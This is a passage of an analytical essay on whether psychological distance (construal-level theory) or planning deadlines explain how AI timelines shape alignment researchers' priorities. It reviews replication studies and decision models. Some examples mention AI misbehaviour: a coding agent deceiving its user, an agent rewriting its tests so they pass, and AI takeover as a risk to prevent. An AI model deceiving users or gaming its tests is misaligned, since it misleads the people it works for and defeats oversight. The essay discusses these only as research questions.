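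The flaw mattered much more for social distance. Participants there described the actions of an invented person who was either like or unlike them. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, 26, who had a similar education and shared several of her interests, or about Paul, 44, who had little in common with her. Under the theory, descriptions of Paul should be more abstract. Participants instead described people like themselves more abstractly, an effect of −0.27. They had also described those people more positively, and the effect vanished (0.006) once the analysis allowed for how positive each description sounded.

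Place made almost no difference. Participants imagined living in a new home just outside their own city or near a distant one, and the effect was 0.04 (interval −0.03 to 0.11), compared with 0.55 in the original study of 68 students. Likelihood also made almost no difference. Participants imagined that they would help a friend move house if the friend got a job, with the chance of getting the job set at either 95% or 5%. The effect was 0.03 (interval −0.05 to 0.11), even though the two chances felt almost two standard deviations apart. This experiment gives no reason to expect that doubting whether transformative AI will ever arrive is enough by itself to make people think about it more abstractly, though doubt may well change their thinking in other ways.

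An alignment version of the form would have the same flaw unless its designers removed it. A researcher might choose "keeping people in charge of AI" over "reading one log entry in fifty" as a description of their job because the first sounds more flattering, regardless of when they expect the transition.

### What the theory's defenders object to

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, blames the replication's methods. It argues that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. As evidence for the effect, it cites recent preregistered studies with large samples (a description that fits the experiment of Sánchez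 and colleagues), a reanalysis of some of the replication data, and a new replication study. The reanalysis and the new study both show an effect of distance in time.

The point about attention is partly persuasive. Removing the people who had forgotten the date did not increase the effect, but a participant can remember the word "tomorrow" without having imagined that day. Sánchez and colleagues made their students spend a full minute on it and found a larger effect.

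Bad translations are a less convincing explanation. If they had hidden a sizeable effect in some countries, results should have differed between labs with good and bad translations. The labs' results varied no more than expected by chance, and exploratory analyses showed no sign that country or language mattered. Over 2,500 of the participants were in the United States.

The supposedly weak manipulation was almost word for word the one that Liberman and Trope had used. If asking people to imagine chores "next year" is too weak to move 2,941 of them by more than a third of an answer, it is hard to see why it moved 32 people by nearly a full standard deviation. Defenders can keep the theory by blaming the instruction, but then they can no longer cite the experiment that launched the theory as evidence for it.

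The commentary also says that the checks did not test the actual manipulations, and this is fair. Calderon and colleagues asked different people about a reworded version, so that the answers would not depend on participants' memories of what they had just done. Those answers show that next year feels further away than tomorrow, but not that people who imagined painting a room next year felt that the painting was far off.

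In the reanalysis and the new study, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time in the predicted direction. For the theory to still explain why alignment researchers disagree, the new effect would have to be several times larger than 0.08, and other labs would have to find it too.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary on the replication, also discusses its design and measurement, but does not treat the outcome as a success or failure for the theory. It proposes that researchers keep the evidence open and reusable so they can revise the theory as results accumulate. That would be useful here because the theory does not currently specify when the effect should be large enough to notice.

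### An audit of twenty published studies

Objections to one replication's translations and instructions cannot explain why other replications failed. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), from a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports a project that picked 20 published studies at random and repeated each with two and a half times as many participants. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a d below about 0.2).

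Nineteen failures do not show that every effect is zero. The project had 6,513 participants, or about 326 per study. A two-group experiment of that size has only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, so if all 20 true effects were that small, about 18 of the studies would have failed. If the true effects had been as large as the 0.28 that Sánchez and colleagues found, about 14 of the 20 should have succeeded. This is only a rough guide because the designs and sample sizes probably varied, but the audit fits the multi-lab result much better than the published literature.

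### Can the measures detect abstraction at all?

One could defend the theory by arguing that the questionnaire measures abstraction poorly. Some of the replicators tested this before they began. They tried five measures of abstraction from the literature, all designed for pencil and paper, on a computer. They told participants directly to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms and checked whether the scores changed. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended, so Calderon and colleagues excluded studies that relied on the other four.

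Those failures weaken the older literature, since a measure that doesn't change when people are told to think abstractly is unlikely to detect a subtle effect of distance. They also narrow the new evidence. On Liberman's advice, the replicators left out perceptual tests too, such as recognising an object from a fragmented picture. The replication therefore rests on a single questionnaire about why and how people do things, while the theory also covers, for example, how broadly people sort objects into categories. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a modified version of the questionnaire that may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

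The form is sensitive enough to show large changes. Direct instructions to think abstractly or concretely changed scores by 1.42 standard deviations (84% in the terms used above), almost 18 times the effect of changing the date. Some of the difference may come from participants giving the answers that the instructions seemed to call for. Even so, people can evidently shift between purposes and means when asked, but they hardly do so when only the date changes.

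A researcher whose job is to evaluate next month's model is constantly asked "how", while a philosopher writing about whose interests AI should serve is asked "why". If people respond to such demands roughly as strongly as the participants did, their jobs could easily produce differences in how they think about alignment that look like effects of timelines. The theory also proposes that distance changes people's choices and moral judgements by making them think more abstractly, but it is unclear how this could happen if distance barely has that effect on their thinking.

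### Distance and concreteness in ordinary writing

Researchers can also measure abstraction in what people write, without a questionnaire. In an experiment described by Soderberg and colleagues, Fujita and colleagues (2006) showed New York University students a video and asked them to describe it in writing. Some students thought the university had filmed it in Manhattan, and others thought it came from the campus in Florence. Coders rated the language as more abstract when students believed the scene was in Florence. Everyone described the same kind of scene, so the subject matter could not account for the difference. However, this study also needs a large replication, because it comes from the same paper as the experiment on place that failed to replicate with 2,973 people.

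Other researchers have studied natural text, including Snefjella and Kuperman in *Concreteness and psychological distance in natural language use* (2015) and Bhatia and Walasek in *Event construal and temporal distance in natural language* (2016). Sánchez and colleagues cite both papers alongside the suggestion that experiments would work better with dates further apart. In this kind of research, each word gets a concreteness rating, which is high for a word like "lamp" and low for one like "justice". Researchers can then compare the average ratings of passages about near and distant things.

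The method can draw on far more text than any lab could collect, covering distances of decades as well as days, and the people who wrote the text weren't trying to please an experimenter. It also avoids a problem with the form, which tends to make purposes sound nicer than means.

But text studies don't randomly assign subjects to writers. People would use different words for tomorrow's dentist appointment than for their retirement in thirty years, even if distance had no effect on how they think. They also know more about what will happen tomorrow, and a correlation between dates and words cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of distance.

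Word ratings are also a poor guide to whether a text is about values, since a writer can discuss ends in concrete words or means in abstract ones. To apply the method to alignment, researchers would need to have readers sort passages by whether they concern ends or means, and to compare what the same writer says about the same kind of AI system arriving at different dates.

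## Experiments on choices and values, and on dates for advanced AI

How far away an event is in time could affect people's choices, including what to work on first, even if it hardly changes how they describe actions such as locking a door. Psychologists have tested this with coursework, lotteries and moral judgements, and two political scientists have tested it with the date of transformative AI.

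### Interesting work or easy work

The experiment most like a choice between alignment projects is the fourth study in Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper. Students on an introductory social psychology course at Tel Aviv University had to complete two real assignments, one starting immediately and the other nine weeks later, with a week for each. They could choose an interesting topic, such as romantic love, or a dull one, such as the history of social psychology. The readings were either in Hebrew, their native language, or in English, which made the work harder.

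Students would accept a dull topic for the immediate assignment if the readings were easy, but for the later one they would accept hard readings if the topic was interesting. Trope and Liberman treat interest as desirability and difficulty as feasibility, so the theory predicts this change in weights. The choice also had real consequences for the students.

Equal working time does not rule out every practical explanation, though. A student may know about a lab report due this week and a family wedding on Saturday, but not yet know of any commitments nine weeks away. It would then make sense to choose the easy readings now and the hard ones later, however abstractly the student pictured them.

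The fifth study fits that explanation too. Liberman and Trope asked about 130 people how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying, attending classes, watching television and doing paid work, either next week or in a week a year away. On average, people planned 67.5 hours for next week and 81.5 for the distant week. Those who planned more academic hours for next week planned fewer non-academic ones (r = −0.42), but for the distant week the two were nearly unrelated (r = 0.09). Trope and Liberman conclude that people planning far ahead consider each activity separately and overlook the time it takes from the others. The participants may also simply have expected to be less busy in a year. Either way, a researcher planning for the 2040s could easily list work on values, oversight and theory as if the three did not compete for the same staff.

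Being busy cannot explain the results of some later experiments. In one, Trope and Liberman offered people activities that alternated a main task with an unrelated filler task, such as judging how funny cartoons were and comparing lists of numbers during the breaks. People preferred an interesting main task with a boring filler to the reverse, and more strongly when the activity was a few weeks away than when it was about to start. In another experiment, greater distance in time made people care more about a radio's sound and less about its built-in clock.

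Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) asked people to bid on 20 gambles, to be played either that day or two months later. A 90% chance of about $9 and a 10% chance of $80 are both worth $8 on average, but people bid most for likely small prizes when the draw was that day and for unlikely large ones when it was two months away. Being busy doesn't explain this difference, since it doesn't affect the odds in a lottery. Of all these results, this one most strongly supports the prediction that long timelines favour ambitious research.

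Distance in time may also affect how critically people look at a plan. *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* reports that people thought of more arguments for new exam procedures, and fewer against them, when the change was further off. Freitas, Salovey and Liberman (2001) found that people preferred accurate but unflattering feedback for the distant future and flattering but uninformative feedback for the near future. If developers behave like this, a company might readily agree to a harsh outside audit of its models scheduled for next year but resist one scheduled for next week.

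All these results need independent confirmation, because the theory's founders took part in most of the experiments. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the 1998 paper's first study, its effect shrank from 0.92 to 0.08. Blessmann, Helfers and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future*, registered a replication of the assignment study to test whether interest has more influence on choices for the distant future, but no outcome appears to be public. The 1998 paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, lists only the replication by Calderon and colleagues, so the assignment study still rests on its original sample after 28 years.

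### Do values guide distant plans?

Eyal and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people's values predict their plans for the distant future better than their plans for the near future. According to *Manipulating the odds*, a paper on cheating, the psychologists measured each participant's values and then described eleven hypothetical situations, each with an action that fitted one of those values. Values and intentions correlated more strongly when the situation was in the distant future.

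The third experiment added practical considerations, which predicted what people intended to do soon, while values predicted what they intended to do later. The fourth varied both the date of an action and how people thought about it. Intentions matched values more closely when people thought about the action in high-level terms. The wording of a survey question could therefore affect how closely alignment researchers' answers follow their values, regardless of when they expect transformative AI.

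A similar pattern may hold for opinions about policy. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* (2010) reports an experiment in which participants read about an invented proposal to raise tuition fees, which would have cost some of them money. Financial interest was the better predictor of their views when the increase was near, and opposition to equality was the better predictor when it was distant. This suggests that people's personal stakes in AI should affect their views more as the transition approaches. For example, an engineer whose company is about to release a model has a financial interest in what counts as safe enough, and that interest might influence the engineer's views more with a three-year timeline than with a twenty-year one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

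*Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (Agerström and Björklund, 2009) reports five experiments on situations that set selfishness against altruism. When the situation was further off, people said they would be more likely to act altruistically, would feel guiltier about acting selfishly, and would consider selfishness more immoral. How strongly they held the relevant values made a difference. These results are compatible with the theory's claim that distance strengthens whatever values a person already has, since most people value altruism to some degree. But Hanson would also expect them from people trying to make a good impression, because people can promise to be generous next year without giving anything up.

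Values can also conflict, and thinking abstractly does not determine which one people act on. *Manipulating the odds* describes work by Rixom and Mishra in which people led to think abstractly tended to behave more honestly, but less honestly when dishonesty would earn money for charity.

Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do, but Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes a study that asked how people actually live. Just over 1,000 people wrote about a day in their future, either far ahead or a few weeks away. Those who imagined the distant day felt more connected to their future selves and reported living more in line with their values. Participants were reporting on their own behaviour, so the exercise may have made them notice their good behaviour more, or want to notice it.

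### The dispute over moral judgement

Many value-level questions about AI require judging both an act and its circumstances. If a coding agent deceives its user to protect a third party, for example, people have to decide whether the deception matters more than the reason for it. Construal-level theory predicts that people will give more weight to the general rule when the act is distant and to the circumstances when it is near.

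Eyal, Liberman and Trope tested this in 2008 with stories about people who break a moral rule without harming anyone. In one, a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and tell nobody. In others, people eat a dead pet dog or dust with the national flag. Participants judged the acts more harshly when they were set next year rather than tomorrow, and judged good deeds with a selfish benefit more favourably when they were further in the future. In 2012 Gong and Medin repeated one of the experiments on time and found the opposite. They also tried to make people think abstractly or concretely without changing the date. People thinking concretely judged more harshly, which is again the opposite of what the theory predicts.

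Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the conflict. Both earlier teams gave them materials and data. Žeželj and Jokić preregistered their plan, ran four experiments with students in Belgrade, and combined their data with those of the other laboratories.

| What differed between the groups | Participants, all labs combined | Combined result |
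| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong act set tomorrow or next year | 210 | No clear difference (0.07 standard deviations milder for next year) |
| A good deed set tomorrow or next year | 131 | No clear difference (0.06 more favourable for next year) |
| A wrong act judged from one's own viewpoint or another person's | 145 | Harsher from another person's viewpoint (0.62), as predicted |
| Practice with "how" or "why" questions before judging wrong acts | 163 | Harsher after "how" questions (0.34), the reverse of the prediction |

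In the Israeli laboratory's data, participants judged wrong acts more harshly when the acts were distant in time. In the American data they judged them more mildly, and the Serbian data showed no reliable effect. The interval for the combined estimate runs from 0.32 in the milder direction to 0.19 in the harsher one, so an effect as small as the one Calderon and colleagues found for descriptions of actions remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

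Culture also mattered. The Israeli students thought it wrong to dust with the flag, rating it −2.5 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, while the Serbian students found it slightly acceptable, at 0.6. To test whether distance strengthens a value, an experiment has to use one that the participants hold.

In *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, Gong and Medin pointed out that none of the studies of time and moral judgement they discussed had checked whether the later date made people think more abstractly. It may well not have done so, since dates had little effect on the descriptions people chose in the large replication.

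The original authors, Eyal, Liberman and Trope, also replied, and acknowledged that it was "challenging" to explain why their result for social distance had replicated but their result for time had not. They suggested that the stories involve purity and authority, which social distance might bring to mind more than time does. This is possible, but they had used the same theory and the same stories to predict the effect of time.

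Žeželj and Jokić had a better explanation for the questions about "how" and "why". Asking why siblings slept together may lead people to think of excuses (they were in love, they were alone) instead of the rule the siblings broke. To test this, they asked 83 students to think about either how or why someone had done such things, or gave them no instruction. Students who thought about "why" reported thinking less about the moral value and more about the circumstances. They also judged the acts less harshly, though that difference was only marginally significant. The psychologists then gave 107 students the same instructions about good deeds. Students who thought about "why" rated the deeds as slightly less virtuous, 4.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was also only marginally significant.

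Žeželj and Jokić suggest that a "why" question can be about a cause as well as a goal. Both kinds of answer are common in alignment. An engineer who asks why an agent rewrote its tests, for example, may conclude that training had rewarded it for passing them. This causal explanation may make the act seem more excusable without raising the question of what the agent ought to want. So even if a distant date led researchers to ask "why" more often, they would not necessarily think more about values.

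### Telling people when transformative AI will arrive

Only one known experiment varies the predicted date of transformative AI. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly assigned each to a control group or to one of three messages, which said that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. They then measured how worried people were and whether they supported a universal basic income, limits on automation, or funding to retrain workers.

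The earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for any of the three policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, they found that reading any of the messages raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, a news report from Menon's university, UC Merced, says participants were slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs when the date was earlier.

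The study's earliest and latest dates are 34 years apart, so it matches disagreements about timelines much better than a comparison of tomorrow with next year does. It is also fairly large. Assuming four groups of equal size, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them, though it could easily have missed a difference of 0.08.

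A more serious limitation is that, according to UC Merced, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when respondents thought job losses would occur. Many people who read "2026" evidently did not come to expect job losses that year, so the experiment mostly shows the effect of reading a date, which may differ from the effect of believing it. A researcher with a three-year timeline usually believes it, and may have changed jobs or put off buying a house because of it.

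The policies also don't correspond to the distinction between ends and means, so support for retraining could rise or fall without showing whether a person had thought about what AI is for. No known experiment varies the arrival date and then measures which kind of safeguard people prefer, such as monitoring AI systems or deciding whose interests the systems should serve. Such an experiment would address how timelines affect views of alignment, and it would be cheap to run on the public.

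*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The messages did not vary the date of a single risk, so the result does not show that nearer risks move people more. Losing a job is also more familiar than extinction, easier to imagine, and less unpleasant to think about, which could explain part of the difference.

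The simulation experiments in *The As-If Machine* separate nearness from subject matter better, because one comparison group read an expert's account of the same risk. The experiments covered a risk to science funding and a risk from weak satellite cybersecurity. The simulation made both feel closer by similar amounts, but its effects on policy attitudes were very different. Compared with the expert's account, it shifted attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, the shifts were 0.10 (not statistically significant) and 0.67. Something other than closeness must therefore explain most of the difference between the two issues. Perhaps people already had firmer opinions about science funding. Menon and Zhang also connect their result to a larger literature showing that making a risk feel nearer does not necessarily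 increase support for policies against it.

### From students' weeks to researchers' decades

Apart from the survey on AI dates, these experiments seldom involved events more than a year away. Participants chose coursework, planned their own weeks, or judged strangers described in short stories. Most were students, though one of the 2008 studies of moral judgement recruited workers from security firms.

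Choosing a research project also differs from choosing coursework. The students' "desirable" assignment was the one they would enjoy, while an alignment researcher may find a question very important but tedious. A student's poor choice mostly affects that student, whereas a researcher's choice affects colleagues and possibly everyone else. Researchers also have managers and funders who ask whether a project will work, which could lead them to consider feasibility even when the goal is far away. No experiment of this kind has tested groups of experts who argue for months before deciding.

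The most important difference is that the students' whole assignment was nine weeks off, including the hard reading, while a researcher who expects the transition in twenty years starts work now and runs into the difficulties this year. Only the purpose of the researcher's work is distant. Construal-level theory doesn't clearly imply whether people will picture such a project as near or distant. If they picture the work itself, feasibility should dominate researchers' choices whatever their timelines.

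Ordinary discounting should even have the opposite effect. Alignment work requires effort first and brings its benefit later. A benefit twenty years away is worth less today than the same benefit three years away, but the effort is the same, so difficulty should discourage a researcher with a longer timeline more than one with a shorter timeline.

The closest equivalent to the Tel Aviv students is a researcher deciding today what to work on in 2035. If the 1998 result is real, that researcher will probably choose something very interesting and very hard, such as working out whose wishes an AI system should follow.

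## Planning models: what a deadline alone would change

Even a researcher who pictured a transition in 2029 as vividly as one in 2046 should choose different work for the two dates. A project that finishes after the transition can do little to shape it, so an early date favours projects that produce useful results quickly. These are often concrete projects, such as building a monitor for an existing model. Psychology can explain only the differences between researchers that remain after accounting for this effect.

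### A quick project against a slow one

The simplest model treats the transition as a deadline on an unknown date. A project that pays off after T years is worth its value, V, times the chance that the transition has not yet come. If the risk is the same every year and the median is m years away, that chance halves every m years:

expected value = V × 2^(−T/m)

Suppose a monitor takes one year to develop and is worth 1, while a theory of how to keep AI systems correctable takes eight years and is worth 4. If the median arrival time for transformative AI is three years, the monitor has the higher expected value, at 0.79 compared with 0.63. If the median is fifteen years, the theory has the higher expected value, at 2.76 compared with 0.95. The two are equal at a median of 3.5 years. Because the theory takes seven years longer, it has to be worth 2^(7/m) times as much as the monitor to match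 its expected value, where m is the median in years. That is about five times as much with a three-year median and 1.4 times with a fifteen-year median.

People who advise on AI policy face a practical problem. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

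In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule for such choices, which they apply to matters such as retirement and the age at which animals reproduce. It is best to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to collect the reward when the two are equal. Here the discount rate comes from the yearly risk of a transition, about 21% if the median wait is three years and 4.5% if it is fifteen. Tannira and Bettencourt also point out that a choice depends only on the difference between the two rates. A researcher who picks the monitor may therefore expect the transition soon, or may just doubt that eight years of theory would achieve much.

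In this model, a later transition makes both projects more valuable, but the theory project gains more than the monitor. In the earlier example of construal-level theory, the monitor lost value as the transition moved further away. Surveys could look for this difference by asking researchers to rate each project separately instead of ranking them. If only the deadline mattered, a later transition would not lead anyone to rate the monitor lower.

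### Two planners with the same median

Nobody knows the yearly risk of a transition, and that uncertainty makes slow projects more worthwhile. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the risk is constant but unknown, the chance of going a long time without a transition falls more slowly than the formula above implies, because each year without one is evidence that the risk is low. In the simplest version, the chance of no transition after T years is m/(m + T).

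| Median | Risk known: monitor | Risk known: theory | Risk unknown: monitor | Risk unknown: theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| 15 years | 0.95 | 2.76 | 0.94 | 2.61 |

Two researchers with the same three-year median can therefore reasonably choose different projects. The median at which the projects are equally valuable drops from 3.5 years to 1.3 when the risk is unknown. Ord's timeline has the long tail that favours slow work. With his median of twelve years, a constant known risk would put the last 10% of the probability beyond 40 years, but Ord puts it beyond 100, close to the 108 years in the unknown-risk version.

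Even with a constant known risk, the median is a poor deadline. If a project's value grows in proportion to the years spent on it and it pays off only at the end, the length with the highest expected value is about 1.44 times the median, or 4.3 years for someone with a median of three. A project of that length still has a 63% chance of finishing too late.

### Long shots

A deadline also affects whether an idea that will probably fail is worth trying. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between an option with a known reward and one that may be either worthless or excellent, where a single try shows which. Trying the uncertain option usually means a loss at first, but if it succeeds, the gain recurs in every later period.

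Suppose an untested approach to alignment has a 10% chance of working and takes a year to try. If transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and the median arrival is three years away, the approach is worth trying only if the established one yields less than 35% of what the new one would yield if it worked. With a median of fifteen years, the threshold is 71%. Long timelines make ambitious research more attractive because they leave more time to use a discovery. Construal-level theory also predicts that people with long timelines will prefer long shots, even if they have no extra time.

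### A known target

An early transition will probably use methods researchers can already study, while a late one may not. Nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The model can also include this. Suppose the chance that a method built for today's models still works halves every five years. If the yearly chance of the transition is constant and the median wait is m years, the method has a 5/(5 + m) chance of still working when the transition comes. That is 63% for a median of three years and 25% for a median of fifteen. Unlike a deadline, this makes concrete work less valuable the later the transition comes, as construal-level theory also predicts.

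What people think alignment requires can also depend on the kind of AI they expect. Forethought suggests that current AI may be unusually safe, because models trained on human text learn about human values in depth, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. It would be much harder to instil human goals in a system that had learned to win strategy games like StarCraft from scratch. Someone who expects the transition early could therefore reasonably think that alignment requires less work on specifying human values, because they expect a system that has already learned a lot about them.

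However, a planner who expects AI soon can still work on values. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that preparing for early AI may mean assuming a particular kind of system, so that at least some cases are solved. Cotton-Barratt's example of direct work suited to early AI was the value-loading problem, or how to give an AI system the right values. There were no general-purpose language models to monitor in 2015, so short timelines were not yet a reason to work on monitoring them.

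### How much difference the work would make

The value of a project also depends on leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work would improve the outcome if the transition came at a particular time. Leverage varies partly because more people will have worked on the problem by a later date.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) considered a transition that surveyed experts thought was 25 to 35 years away. He argued that research on a specific risk is often worth less when done so early, because people cannot yet see which problems will matter, what tools they will have, or what others will solve anyway. He estimated that such research could be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while checking that the field is heading in the right direction, gaining skills, and attracting people and money could be worth ten times as much if done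 early.

This advice helps distinguish the effects of planning from those of construal. A planner with a long timeline might train students or raise funds, and neither has much to do with questions about values. If researchers who expect a late transition turn to ethics but not to recruitment, the deadline is a poor explanation for their choice.

Cotton-Barratt quantified the choice between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") and preparing for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of very uncertain difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. Doubling the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success whether ten people or a thousand were already working on it, so one extra person matters more when few others will contribute.

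The model for the direct value of work multiplies three ratios. The inputs are median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as well aimed at AI that came soon.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The product was 3.3, so extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely. A second model counted only the further work that today's work would attract. It multiplied the same 0.22 by 3, the ratio of past work on the two problems. The product was 0.66, so work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable.

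The estimates varied so much that the direct-value model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest figures and 153 with everyone's highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the field should perhaps pay more attention to early AI. "Soon" also meant by 2035, a date that Forethought now counts as a medium timeline.

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) uses a career example to show how leverage can reverse a choice. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make their work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If the transition is due at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work after the degree would achieve as much as seven years without it.

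But important decisions about AI will come both before and after any single milestone. In tlevin's figures, 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage, because fewer people are doing it and its targets are better known, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

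A multiplier of just 1.2 would produce a tie. The figure of three is a crude adaptation of answers to a different question in a 2024 survey, and tlevin says it may be totally wrong. The example shows that leverage can determine the answer, but it is weak evidence about what that answer is.

Value-level work might have more leverage if timelines are long. Forethought distinguishes preventing an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups that use AI. The second kind of work helps only if people avoid a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. It therefore suggests that people working to improve the future should focus on a transition ten or more years away, while people who can start direct work against takeover now should focus on an earlier one.

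A researcher whose forecast moved from 2029 to 2046 might follow this reasoning and shift attention from monitoring to whose values prevail, as construal-level theory would predict. But Forethought presents the argument tentatively, in a rough research note, and is unsure whether people could improve the future more on longer timelines. It also thinks people are especially likely to commit hastily to the wrong values on short timelines, which is a reason to work on values sooner.

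### Research that more people cannot speed up

The models so far treat the length of a project as fixed. Money and staff can shorten some projects but not others. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* is a LessWrong discussion of an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares that the hardest theoretical work is serial. In his view, such work seems to need someone to think about a problem for years on end, as Einstein did before arriving at general relativity.

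In a toy example, Soares supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If the yearly chance of the transition is constant and the median time until it happens is three years, there is a 31% chance of having five years before it and a 0.3% chance of having 25. With a median of twenty years, the chances are 84% and 42%.

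Someone with the longer timeline should start the 25-year pieces of the theory now, since nobody can catch up on them later. Someone with the shorter one has almost no chance of finishing them and might do better to try to delay the transition. Both could agree that alignment requires the theory, yet the one with the shorter timeline would not work on it. What people work on is therefore poor evidence of what they think alignment requires.

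Soares thinks work close to the behaviour of current models is easier to divide among many people, while work that needs new concepts is more serial. If so, short timelines favour experiments over theory regardless of how people picture the future. But nobody knows how serial alignment research is. In 2014, Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other, and noted that examples from business involved a couple of years at most. AI systems that do theoretical research could also shorten the serial steps, though the most capable ones may arrive too close to the transition to help much.

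### The case for slow projects

Ord now argues that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an influence. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that about half of the options that take five to ten years to pay off, and that look best before considering timelines, would still be best afterwards.

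The 80% figure depends on his forecast. With a median of three years and a constant yearly risk, the book would keep only 31% of its value and would have to be about 2.5 times as valuable as a one-year project to match it. But projects often differ in value by more than that. In the interview that Wiblin summarises, Ord says that even a 50% loss would hardly matter if the slow project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good.

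Ord also thinks people avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. This bias would make people prefer quicker work without changing how abstract that work is. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking silly had the opposite effect, because it discouraged people from preparing for early AI that would probably never come.

The main reply to Ord is that work aimed at an early transition helps more with a late one than vice versa. If the transition does not come by 2029, people who built monitors for it will still have their skills and some of their tools. Forethought makes a similar point about the research community that such work builds, but adds that delaying some work for long timelines has drawbacks. tlevin notes that researchers preparing for a late transition have to guess at a situation that may be quite different from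 today's.

Transfer matters most when the projects are about equally valuable. Suppose work aimed at an early transition keeps half its value if the transition comes late, while work aimed at a late transition keeps a tenth of its value if the transition comes early. If each is worth the same in the case it is meant for, the early-aimed work is better when the chance of an early transition is above 36%. Without transfer, that threshold would be 50%. If the late-aimed work is worth four times as much in its own case, the threshold with transfer rises to 85%.

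Betting on an early date can also do harm if the transition comes late. According to Wiblin, Ord worries that people will sacrifice their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are ahead now. He recommends that different people specialise in different dates. If a volcano might erupt within a year or in ten, the town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a late one. The planners and the diggers have different priorities, but they can still agree about what would keep the town safe.

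### Telling the explanations apart

A deadline and a known technology can therefore produce most of the differences in priorities that construal-level theory predicts. Claims about what alignment requires are more informative if the comparison specifies the AI system, although people who are short of time may persuade themselves that whatever they can finish will be enough.

The clearest test would change the date but not the time available. Researchers could plan a two-year programme that ends when a specified AI system arrives, running from 2027 to 2029 in one version and from 2044 to 2046 in the other. Both versions would have to give them the same staff, knowledge and earlier work by others. Only construal-level theory predicts that their plans would differ, and the large replication suggests that any difference would be very small.

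| Explanation | Priority claims | Requirement claims | Date changes, time for work does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construal | An earlier date favours implementation-level work, and a later date favours value-level questions | They shift in the same direction, even for the same AI system | Both kinds of claim still shift |
| Deadline | An earlier date favours whatever pays off quickly, whether it concerns ends or means | No change | No change |
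| Known technology | An earlier date favours work on current models, and a later date favours work that would apply to many kinds of system | They change if people expect a different kind of system | No change if the system is the same |

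## Surveys of AI safety researchers and leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees before the event when they expected AGI and which problems deserved more resources. The summit is for people who lead work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. This seems to be the only survey of the AI safety field that separately reports the priorities of people with shorter and longer timelines.

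### What the summit's attendees wanted

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

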